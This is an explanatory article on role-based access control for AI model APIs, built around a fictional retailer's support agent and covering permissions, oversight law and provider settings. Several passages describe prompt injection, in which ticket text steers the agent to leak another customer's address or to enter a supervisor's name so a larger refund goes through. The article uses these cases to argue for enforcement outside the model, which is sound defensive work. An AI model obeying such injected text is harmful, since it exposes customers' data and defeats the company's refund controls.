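# Role-Based Access Control for AI Model APIs and Outputs

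## Background on access control and model APIs

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines what each person or program may do with each resource. In role-based access control (RBAC), an organization attaches permissions to roles, such as "supervisor" or "auditor", and assigns people to those roles instead of giving them permissions directly. The idea goes back to the shared computers of the 1970s. It now has to cover language models, which companies commonly reach through an API (application programming interface), a web address where a program sends text and receives the model's output. These companies have to decide who may send the text, who may change the instructions that go with it, and who may act on the output.

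Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, distinguish authentication, which verifies who is making a request, from authorization, which grants that requester access to something. An API key does some of both, since it is a secret string that identifies the caller of a model API and carries the caller's permissions. They call the entity that receives permissions a "principal" and treat it as the unit of accountability. If six support workers share one key, the provider records one principal and cannot tell the workers apart.

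### A retailer's support assistant

Suppose an online retailer (a fictional one) builds a support assistant on a model that it rents from an outside provider. The assistant reads customers' tickets, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends email. It is an agent, meaning a model that acts by calling tools repeatedly until a task is done. Four kinds of people work with it:

| Role | May | May not |
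| --- | --- | --- |
| Support staff | Read tickets, look up orders, refund up to $50, email customers | Change the assistant's instructions |
| Supervisor | Read tickets, look up orders, approve refunds above $50 | Change the assistant's instructions |
| Developer | Edit the assistant's instructions and its list of tools | Open real tickets or orders |
| Auditor | Read the logs | Change or send anything |

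The assistant also has its own identity, a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. When the assistant issues a refund, the order system records this account as the requester. Because the assistant works for all the support staff, the account needs at least the permissions they use, and it is tempting to give it more.

### The RBAC model

NIST, the US standards agency, credits David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn with formalizing RBAC in 1992. It became an American national standard in 2004, with a revision in 2012. In between, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set out a family of models whose base version has four sets:

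- users (U), the people;
- roles (R), the job functions, each with its authority and responsibility;
- permissions (P), each an approval to perform some operation on some object, such as "look up" on "orders";
- sessions (S), each a stretch of work in which one user switches on some or all of their roles.

Two relations connect the sets. User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, lists which roles each user holds. Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, lists which permissions each role carries. Both are many-to-many, so a user can hold several roles and several roles can carry the same permission.

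The rule for granting access is short. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, wrote it as a function, CheckAccess, which takes a session *s*, an operation and an object. It returns "allowed" exactly when

∃ r ∈ roles(s) such that ((operation, object), r) ∈ PA

Here roles(s) is the set of roles active in the session, which may contain only roles that UA assigns to the session's user. In words, at least one of the user's active roles must carry the permission.

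Suppose Priya, who works in support, opens a session with the "support staff" role active. She can look up an order because PA pairs that role with the permission (look up, orders). If she then tries to edit the assistant's instructions, the system refuses, even though no one wrote a rule against it, because none of her active roles has that permission.

A session can use a permission if any one of its active roles grants it, so the session's permissions are the union of those roles' permissions. Adding a role never removes a permission, which is how long-serving employees who accumulate roles end up able to do nearly everything. In practice, a caller's effective permissions matter most. These are what the caller can do once the system has combined all its roles, groups and key limits.

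Roles make permissions easier to update because people change jobs more often than the jobs themselves change. When Priya moves to another team, an administrator removes one role and adds another instead of changing her permissions one by one. Roles can also make permissions easier to review. Sandhu and colleagues compare roles with groups in Unix, where two files show who belongs to a group but finding out what the group can do generally means searching the entire file system. They want a role's members and permissions to be about equally easy to find, which is most of the scheme's value to the retailer's auditor.

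The 1996 and 2001 papers both define a user as a human being, for simplicity, but note that the concept could extend to autonomous agents. Applying the RBAC model to an AI assistant requires that extension, and the fit is not entirely clean because a session belongs to one user throughout. When a support worker asks an assistant to act on a ticket that a customer wrote, it isn't obvious whose session it is.

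### Adding context: attribute-based control

RBAC decides a request using only the requester's role, while attribute-based access control can use more information. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define the latter as deciding each request by checking attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and, in some cases, the surrounding conditions against a policy. The retailer's role table lets support staff look up orders. An attribute-based policy could limit them to orders that belong to a ticket they currently have open, and allow the lookup only from a company laptop and only to answer that ticket.

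To enforce the $50 limit under pure RBAC, the retailer has to create two permissions, "small refund" and "large refund", and have the order system sort each refund into one or the other. Under attribute-based control, the policy compares the amount with the requester's limit. However, an auditor can no longer print a fixed list of what Priya can do, because that depends on the device, the ticket and the hour. The two approaches are easy to combine, because a role can be one of the attributes.

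### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions the job requires. Sessions help by letting someone with a powerful role activate it only when a task calls for it. RBAC makes least privilege convenient, but Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot enforce the principle, since whoever configures the system can still assign roles carelessly.

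Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone, and fraud therefore takes at least two people. Ferraiolo and colleagues define it using a set of roles and a number *n* of at least two. Under the static version, no user may hold *n* or more roles in the set. A company with four purchasing roles might, for instance, bar anyone from holding three or more of them. Under the dynamic version, a user may hold the roles but may not have *n* or more active in the same session. In their example, a shop worker is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor, and the supervisor can approve corrections to an open cash drawer. To act as supervisor, the worker must first drop the cashier role, which forces the drawer closed.

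Both versions have gaps. Roles can inherit from one another, and a senior role that inherits from two conflicting junior roles brings back the conflict. This is a reason for the retailer not to let "supervisor" inherit everything from "support staff". The formal definition of the dynamic version counts active roles one session at a time, so read literally it allows the same person to be cashier in one session and supervisor in another, although the surrounding text does mention limits across sessions. The retailer wants each refund approved by someone other than the person who requested it. Enforcing that rule requires the refund's history, which the role table does not record.

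### The reference monitor and the confused deputy

A rule also needs something to enforce it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how to protect a shared computer from a malicious user who has every right to be logged in. The central proposal was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

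- nobody can tamper with it;
- it runs on every access, without exception;
- it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson thought the third requirement just as important as the other two, because without it nobody can know whether they hold. A Honeywell system of the time illustrates the point. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system's supervisor program took over on the user's behalf. The supervisor could be counted as part of the monitor, but with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it repeatedly. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in NIST's catalog of security controls, still lists the three requirements almost unchanged.

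A monitor that checks every access can still grant the wrong one if it checks the wrong party's rights. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the engineers gave it the right to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's rights and let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

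That is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own rights on behalf of a person who lacks them. Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse any file in the system directory, but some users had legitimate access there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would gain new ones. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own license and its user's, with no way to specify which one a given write should use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, tokens that each name a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

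The support assistant is in much the same position as the compiler, because it holds a service account with powers and takes in text from customers who lack those powers.

### What happens in one API request

A customer writes that a $30 kettle arrived broken. Priya asks the assistant to deal with the ticket.

1. **Key.** The retailer's server prepares a web request to the provider and puts its API key in the header, apart from the text meant for the model. The provider's server looks up the key, checks what it permits, and rejects a bad request before the model runs.
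2. **System prompt.** The text begins with the developer's instructions, which go ahead of the user's messages. They include the line that refunds above $50 need a supervisor.
3. **User message.** Priya's request comes next.
4. **Retrieved documents.** The retailer's software fetches the ticket and the returns policy and pastes them in. The request now contains words that a stranger wrote.
5. **Tool call.** The model produces a structured request to run an outside function, in this case an order lookup. It has no connection to the order database. The retailer's software picks up the call and runs it under the service account.
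6. **Tool result.** The software adds the order record to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model, with the key again.
7. **Answer.** After one more tool call, for the refund, the model writes a reply to the customer.

A language model receives everything, from the system prompt to tool results, as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text it processes. According to OpenAI's documentation, harmony, the message format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, structures this stream by giving each message one of five labels, including "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant". OpenAI's published code for the format turns the whole conversation into tokens with a single function call. In its sample, a developer's instruction to talk like a pirate and a user's greeting become one sequence.

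OpenAI calls these labels "roles", which unfortunately invites confusion with RBAC roles. A message label marks where text is supposed to come from and carries no permissions. In an earlier description of the scheme, OpenAI (2024) specified that the application always sets the label and the model never generates it, which gives some protection against forgery. But in the same document, OpenAI describes the "user" label as covering both input from end users and, as a catch-all, other data the developer wants to supply. A stranger's ticket could therefore have the same label as Priya's instruction.

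The key never enters this stream. Ordinary code compares it with a record, and no text in a ticket can change the result. But the line about supervisors and $50 is part of the stream, so whether the model follows it depends on how the model responds to everything else there. This allows prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them.

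A model is therefore a poor reference monitor, because outsiders can influence it by writing to it and nobody can test it completely. The provider's check on the key covers the use of the model but not the refund. A dependable check on the refund has to come at step 5, in the software between the model and the order system.

### Request chains and split tasks

CheckAccess checks one operation on one object at one moment. Sandhu and colleagues knew this and placed the control of sequences of operations outside RBAC. They suggested building other controls on top of RBAC for cases such as a purchase requisition, which must go through several steps before it becomes an order. With model APIs, sequences cause two different problems.

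A *request chain* is a sequence of steps in which the output or authority of one step feeds the next. Suppose text in a support ticket causes an assistant to look up another customer's order and email the delivery address to the person who wrote the ticket. The role table allows every step because the assistant may read tickets, look up orders and send email, but passing information from one step to the next discloses the other customer's address.

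A *split task* is a forbidden task that someone divides among many requests, sessions or accounts so that each part looks harmless. For example, a support worker who wants to send a friend $400 can issue eight independent refunds of $50 on eight different days, or borrow colleagues' logins and issue them all in an afternoon.

Request chains and split tasks need different defenses. In a request chain, the steps are directly connected, so software can in principle follow a piece of data from the ticket to the email and stop it there. In a split task, the person's intention may be the only link between the requests, so somebody has to compare requests across days and accounts to notice a pattern. That comparison depends on knowing who is behind each account. Sandhu and colleagues warned that separation of duties fails once one person has two user identifiers, and on a public API a second account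 may require only a second email address.

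## Deciding who may configure, query and rely on a model

The retailer's role table lists what each group may do with the support assistant, but it does not show which permissions are dangerous in the same hands. To see that, it helps to separate three powers over a model:

- *Configuring* means changing how the model behaves for everyone who uses it. It covers the system prompt, the list of tools, fine-tuning (further training on a company's own examples), safety settings such as content filters, and the API keys.
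- *Querying* means sending the model requests. People do this, and so do service accounts and agents.
- *Relying* means acting on what the model returns, as when a support worker pays a refund because the assistant recommended it.

Software can directly check who configures or queries a model, since both require a login or a key. It cannot check what Priya believes after she reads an answer, so the retailer controls reliance through the permissions in its order and email systems, which check what she does next.

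Customers also rely on the assistant, though they hold no role. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The retailer can't stop customers from relying on its emails, so it has to decide which staff may send customers the assistant's output. Programs can also rely on outputs, which causes separate problems when one service hands work to another.

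### Roles for the support assistant

A fuller version of the role table puts a ceiling on supervisors' approvals and divides the developer's old powers among three roles.

| Role | Configure | Query | Rely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support staff | Nothing | Live assistant, on their own tickets | Refund up to $50; email customers |
| Supervisor | Nothing | Live assistant | Approve other people's refunds above $50 and up to $500 |
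| Finance manager | Nothing | Nothing | Approve refunds above $500 |
| Developer | Draft prompts, tool lists, fine-tuning data and safety settings | Test copy, with invented tickets | Nothing |
| Release approver | Accept or reject drafts, without editing them | Test copy, with invented tickets | Nothing |
| Key administrator | Create and cancel keys | Nothing | Nothing |
| Assistant's service account | Nothing | Pass staff requests to the model | Look up orders; pay refunds up to $50, or larger ones with a recorded approval |
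| Auditor | Nothing (reads the logs) | Nothing | Nothing |

The main reason to stop developers from approving their own releases is that a change to the system prompt affects every ticket from the moment it goes live, whereas a wrong refund affects only one order. A developer who accidentally deletes the line about supervisors is likely to miss the gap on rereading, and a dishonest one could add a line that treats a friend's orders as already approved. A second person who compares the old and new versions has a fair chance of catching either change. The approver cannot edit drafts, because nobody would then have reviewed the approver's edits.

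A company with two engineers probably can't spare one as a full-time approver. Both can hold the author and approver roles, provided that the release software blocks any change whose author and approver are the same person.

Fine-tuning is harder to approve than a prompt. An approver can read a prompt, which is a page or two of text. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the huge set of numbers that determine its output, and nobody can check those by reading them, so the approver has to rely on the training examples and test results.

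The developer also has more power than the table shows. Developers are not allowed to open real orders, but they draft the tool list, and the service account can open every order. A developer who slipped in a tool that copied order records to an outside address would get the data without permission to read it. In effect, whoever configures the assistant can use any permission the service account has. This is a reason both to limit that account's permissions and to review the drafts.

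Keys need their own administrator because a key works outside the retailer's software. Anyone who has the live key can send requests from a laptop, with a different system prompt or none, and those requests won't appear in the retailer's own logs. The key therefore stays on the server, where neither developers nor support staff can see it. Providers define their own roles for managing keys.

The auditor has read-only access, because an auditor who could edit prompts would end up reviewing their own work, and one who could delete log entries would make the log unreliable as evidence. Even so, the auditor may see more private data than any support worker does, because the logs contain customers' tickets and addresses.

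Separating querying from relying lets staff get help with decisions they aren't authorized to make. Priya can ask the assistant about a $300 refund and receive a well-argued recommendation, but a supervisor has to approve the payment. The finance manager doesn't query the assistant, because someone who judges a $900 refund from the order record, without first reading the assistant's argument, gives a more independent opinion.

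### When roles multiply

Eight roles are manageable. If the retailer expands to five countries and three brands, and wants different limits for employees and contractors, it may need a separate "support staff" role for every combination under pure RBAC. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 roles, plus another 30 for supervisors. A fourth brand would add ten roles to each group. An administrator who faces a long list of near-identical roles is likely to pick one that works, even though it often grants more access than the user needs.

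Attributes work better here. The retailer keeps one support role, adds a rule that the worker's country and brand must match the order's, and sets the refund limit by contract type. It then maintains ten attribute values (5 + 3 + 2) instead of 30 roles.

A reasonable rule is to use separate roles when people do different jobs, and attributes when only the data they work on differs. Supervisors and support staff therefore need different roles. French and Spanish support staff do the same work on different orders, so they can share a role, with an attribute to distinguish them. Facts that change by the hour, such as who has which ticket open, also belong in attributes, because no administrator could reassign roles that fast.

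Attributes are only as reliable as their source, however. The worker's country should come from the staff directory and the order's value from the order system. If the policy took a customer's status from the ticket, or from the model's summary of the ticket, customers could gain VIP status by claiming it in the ticket.

### Who may rely on an answer

Whether someone should act on the assistant's answer without a second opinion depends on how much a mistake would cost, whether the company can undo it, whether the person can check the answer, and whether they have the authority to overrule it. A rough calculation shows how these fit together. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *d* the share of wrong answers that a check would catch and stop, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

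*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If the assistant is wrong about 5% of refunds, the expected loss on a $30 refund is $1.50. A check that stops 80% of mistakes saves $1.20 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs 50 cents of a worker's time. On a $400 refund the same check saves $16, which is enough to pay for a supervisor to do it.

Reversibility affects *L*. The retailer can recover some mistaken refunds, but it cannot recall an email that gave one customer's address to another, and the harm from that email is hard to estimate in dollars. The retailer should probably require approval for such actions regardless of the calculation.

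Authority affects *d*. Even a worker who is good at noticing mistakes will stop few of them if they aren't allowed to overrule the assistant or must justify every disagreement to a manager.

The ability to check is harder to judge. Blanchard and colleagues, who reviewed research on AI advisors, distinguish skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Priya can easily check a delivery date against the order record, but to check whether the manufacturer's warranty covers a battery fault, she needs someone to give her the warranty. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to corroborate. So *d* is likely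 to be lowest for the answers that most need checking.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured over-reliance in four preregistered experiments. In the third, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each student then received advice from an AI assistant on five of those questions, chosen by the researchers. Some students discussed each question with it for up to five minutes, while others saw only a one-line recommendation. On the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. Some students learned the correct answer after each question, and the rest never did.

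The fifth question was the test. The researchers chose one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and had the assistant recommend the wrong answer. These are the shares of students who switched to it:

| Condition | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
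| One-line recommendation, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line recommendation, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant). With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad assistant and trust the good one, and two-thirds of them then followed the good one when it made its first mistake. This second result is more worrying for the retailer, because it will presumably deploy an assistant that is usually right.

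Across all conditions, 42% of the students who talked with the assistant switched, compared with 17% of those who saw only a recommendation. This supports keeping the finance manager away from the assistant's arguments.

If support staff resisted wrong advice only as often as the students in the 67% group, *d* would be 0.33, and checking the $30 refund would save about 50 cents, which is what the check costs. This estimate is too pessimistic for most support work. The researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. They also chose tricky questions, which an earlier group had answered correctly only 47% of the time, and told students not to look anything up, whereas Priya can open the order record.

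Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The retailer should not assume that promoting someone to supervisor makes them a reliable check on the model's outputs.

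There is also evidence that people trust advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public on an aircraft identification task, and found that participants in both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Unnecessary distrust also does harm, since a worker who overrules good recommendations denies customers refunds they were due.

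Even over-reliance can leave people better off on average. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems that tempt them toward a wrong intuitive answer, and let one group consult a chatbot secretly set to be either right or confidently wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that people working alone got about 46% right, while those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and about 31% when it was not. On these figures, access to the chatbot raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time, since it adds 25 points when right and subtracts 15 points when wrong. A blanket ban on relying on models would therefore usually be a mistake, but limits can be justified by the minority of errors that are expensive or permanent.

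Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings, such as "AI can make mistakes", had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Citing sources worked better, apparently because it makes checking easier, and describing where a particular system tends to fail looked promising.

Showing more of the model's reasoning can backfire. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photos and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made people more likely to follow the AI, even though the researchers had arranged the examples so that the AI was no more accurate when they agreed. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference. For the retailer, this suggests giving Priya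 a link to the order record rather than a longer explanation from the assistant.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the examples. An assistant that answers tickets and pays small refunds would normally fall outside this category. If the retailer used the same model to screen job applicants, that system would probably be high-risk.

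The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to rely too much on automated output), override or ignore the output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This is a form of separation of duties, though legislators can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

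*Article 26* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, tell workers before using it in their workplace, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. The privacy association IAPP warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organization chart does not prove oversight. It wants to see a named reviewer, what they have authority to decide, what triggers their intervention and whom they escalate to. A good role-permission table already records much of this. The law firm DLA Piper also recommends that companies record and analyze overrides to help reveal rubber-stamping and needless distrust.

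Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this division gives the provider the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff and under the deployer's working conditions. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving bias often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. General warnings have shown weak results, so awareness alone may change little.

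Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

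The retailer already has a related duty to attend to its staff's "AI literacy", which the Act has required of all providers and deployers since February 2025. The July amendment softened this duty, so they must take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### How many organizations control access to AI

The most widely quoted figures on how common these controls are come from IBM's annual survey of organizations that have suffered data breaches. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 of them, only 40% of which used access controls on AI models and data. About one in five had a breach involving an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. In the previous survey, of 600 organizations, the figure was 97%, according to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches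 Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

The 92% figure invites the conclusion that missing controls cause AI breaches. By itself it cannot show that. If 92% of the other organizations also lacked controls, the figure would only mean that controls are rare. The missing piece is a comparison group, and the published percentages allow a rough reconstruction. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the share with an AI incident as 21%, or about 126 organizations. The rest follows by subtraction:

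| | AI incident | No AI incident | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access controls on AI | about 10 | about 231 | about 241 |
| No such controls | about 116 | about 245 | about 361 |
| Total | about 126 | about 476 | 602 |

About 8% of the organizations with an AI incident had controls, compared with about 49% of the others. Roughly 4% of organizations with controls had an AI incident, compared with 32% of those without. This gap is large, but it may be exaggerated because the two survey questions may not have measured the same thing. According to Emerging Europe, "proper" controls in the 92% figure include role-based access and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), whereas the 40% figure covers access controls of any kind. An organization with weak controls could therefore count as having them in one answer and lacking them in the other.

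Even a real gap could have other causes. Companies with careful security teams are more likely to have access controls, but also more likely to patch their software and train their staff. People who have just been through an AI breach may judge their old controls more harshly than people who have not. Every organization in the survey had suffered some kind of breach, so the survey cannot compare them with organizations that had none. Emerging Europe notes that the sample is not statistical, that organizations reported on themselves, and that IBM sells identity and security products of the kind the findings favor.

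The fall from 97% to 92% also means little. IBM surveys a different sample each year, and the counts behind the change are small. Roughly two of the 78 organizations with AI breaches had controls in 2025, and roughly ten of 126 did in 2026.

The survey is more useful for showing where companies are exposed. Emerging Europe reports that only 46% of the companies surveyed secured non-human identities, such as service accounts, in their AI work. Compromised APIs, applications and plug-ins accounted for 27% of the AI incidents, tied with cloud misconfigurations as the most common type.

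## Setting permissions and keys on a provider's API

The retailer now has to turn its role table into settings on the provider's platform, using only the roles and permissions the provider offers. Suppose it rents its model from OpenAI, which introduced its current role system in November 2025, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

### Setting up the account

The organization is the retailer's top-level account. It contains projects, each with its own keys, files and members. The retailer creates one project for the live assistant, another for the test copy and a third for screening job applicants, so that a key for one project cannot open another's files. However, OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* says that every project can use fine-tuned models from the Default project, which comes with the account and which nobody can delete. The retailer should therefore train models on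 sensitive tickets outside the Default project.

A group is a list of users that can sync automatically with the company's staff directory. An administrator assigns roles to groups or individuals, either across the organization or in one project. OpenAI supplies five preset roles (owner and reader for the organization; owner, member and viewer for a project) and lets customers build their own from a list of permissions.

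Most of the retailer's staff need no role here, because they reach the model through the retailer's own software. The developer gets a custom role in the test project that allows model requests, file uploads and fine-tuning. The retailer can't create the key administrator role in its table, which manages keys and does nothing else, because OpenAI does not let custom roles include the permissions for managing service accounts or administering a project. Only owners have those permissions, and owners can also query models, upload files and start fine-tuning jobs. The retailer has to either trust an owner with the extra powers or put an owner's credential inside a small program that only creates and cancels keys. The permissions also don't distinguish between drafting a change and approving it, so the two-person rule for new prompts has to stay in the retailer's release software.

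The live assistant needs a service account, which works only inside its own project. OpenAI creates a key along with the account, and by default this key can read and write everything in the project. An administrator can't restrict the key in the form and has to remember to do it afterward. A script can restrict the key when creating it. The sample request in OpenAI's *Service accounts* creates a key with only the permission to generate responses.

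People's own keys also start with full permissions unless someone chooses "restricted" or "read only". The last step is to limit which models each project may use, how fast it may send requests to each model, and how much it may spend in a month.

### Calculating effective permissions

OpenAI uses one rule for its dashboard (the website where people manage the account) and another for API keys. In the dashboard, a user's permissions in a project are the union of all their roles, whether they hold them directly or through a group:

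dashboard permissions = organization roles ∪ project roles

A request with a key succeeds only if the key has the permission and one of the user's project roles grants it too:

key permissions = key's own limits ∩ project roles

For example, a key can list the available models only if it has permission to read models and its user has a project role with the same permission. Limiting a key can therefore take permissions away.

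Suppose the retailer hires Marco, a contractor, to review the training files in its live project. He only needs to read them. Nobody can join a project without first belonging to the organization, so an administrator invites him as an organization "reader", which sounds harmless, and then makes him a "viewer" of the live project. These are the results under OpenAI's mid-2026 permission table:

| Resource | Project viewer | Organization reader | Marco in the dashboard | Marco with an unrestricted key |
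| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model requests | None | Send | Send | None |
| Files | Read | Read, write | Read, write | Read |
| Fine-tuning jobs | Read | Read, write | Read, write | Read |
| Searchable document collections | None | Read, write | Read, write | None |

The preset reader role can create fine-tuning jobs and write files. It already includes everything a viewer can do, so making Marco a viewer doesn't restrict him in the dashboard. He can upload new training examples and start a job with them, which is a power to configure. The resulting model would not go live until someone pointed the assistant at it, but an altered file could end up in the developer's next training run.

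The last column assumes a literal reading of OpenAI's rule, in which only project roles count for keys. But OpenAI also states that organization roles apply in every project and that the same permissions govern the dashboard and the API, which suggests that organization roles count for keys too. I would not assume the key is safer than the dashboard without testing it, and OpenAI recommends checking access from a non-owner account.

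The damage is probably limited to the live project, because people with OpenAI's standard roles can see only the projects they belong to, unless they own the organization. To prevent it altogether, OpenAI advises putting contractors in a group with no organization-level role and giving them narrow roles in specific projects. This is slightly awkward because the standard form for adding project members lists people who hold the reader role. After the invitation, the administrator should check which roles Marco has.

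People can also keep access longer than intended, because role changes and updates from the staff directory can take up to 30 minutes to spread. Marco may still have access at 12:29 if an administrator dismisses him at noon. The administrator should also revoke his keys.

The reader role does not seem to have narrowed since mid-2026. As of November, readers could still create, update and delete resources, according to OpenAI's *Production best practices*, and OpenAI lists no change to the preset roles between June and late November. It did add controls on keys and spending. Since September 15, administrators have been able to allow only service-account keys, allow only user-owned keys, or block all key creation. Existing keys keep working under all three settings.

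### How other providers' systems differ

Anthropic calls its projects "workspaces" and offers a fixed list of roles in its Console, the website for API customers. Anthropic's *Claude Console roles and permissions* lists six, from User to Admin, while its *Admin API* lists five, leaving out Limited Developer. Permissions also add up here, because the organization role is a baseline that a workspace role can extend. But the baseline is lower, so Marco would have started with much less access. A User can send test requests in the Console's Workbench but cannot see API keys, and an administrator has to add each User to a workspace explicitly.

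The Limited Developer role suits the retailer's developers. They can manage keys and use the API but cannot view records of past sessions or download files, which helps keep them from seeing customers' tickets. But no role on the fixed list fits the key administrator or an auditor who never queries the model, because every role, even Billing, includes the Workbench.

Administrative keys need particular care. According to Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key*, those created in the Console have no adjustable permissions, so each one has full access to nearly all administrative functions. An ordinary key can be almost as powerful if an administrator creates it as a personal key without tying it to one workspace, because it then has the administrator's own permissions, including the right to manage members.

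Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a more expressive system called IAM (Identity and Access Management). Administrators write policies that allow or deny particular actions on particular resources, and can add conditions such as the caller's network address. An explicit denial overrides any grant. The retailer could deny all write actions to contractors, and Marco would stay read-only whatever other roles he was given. OpenAI's union rule doesn't allow this. However, an administrator may have to read several policies together to work out what Marco can do, a drawback of attribute-based control in general.

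Companies can use Anthropic's models through AWS. According to AWS's documentation, IAM authorizes the requests even when the caller uses an API key. Anthropic's own functions for managing members and API keys aren't available on that platform, so the retailer would manage both in AWS.

Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, lets an administrator grant a role access to one model and withhold another (*Role-Based Access Control for Cortex LLM Models*, 2025). The administrator can combine these grants with a general list of approved models. The retailer could use this to reserve an expensive model for its analysts. OpenAI's platform applies model permissions to whole projects, so two people who need different models need different projects. As announced, Snowflake's model roles control only which models someone may use, not what the person asks or what happens to the answer.

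### Identifying the people behind one key

None of these systems covers Priya, who has no account with the provider. Her requests, her colleagues' requests and the text of every customer's ticket arrive under the assistant's service account, so the provider cannot check whether Priya may refund $400.

This is a different situation from colleagues passing a key around. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* forbids that and tells each team member to get a separate key. An application that serves many people through one service account is normal, but it has to keep track of those people itself. For the support assistant, this could work as follows:

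1. Priya signs in to the retailer's software, which looks up her role in the staff directory and opens a session.
2. The software keeps her user ID with that session on the server, separate from the text that goes to the model.
3. It sends her request to the provider with the service account's key.
4. When the model returns a tool call, the software finds the session that produced it and checks Priya's permissions before using the service account.
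5. It logs her user ID, the tool call and the provider's request number together.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. A developer might give the refund tool a field for the staff member's name and let the model fill it in. Text in a ticket could then cause the model to enter a supervisor's name, and the order system would apply the supervisor's limit. The name has to come from the session. If the order system passes the job to another service, it has to pass along Priya's identity too.

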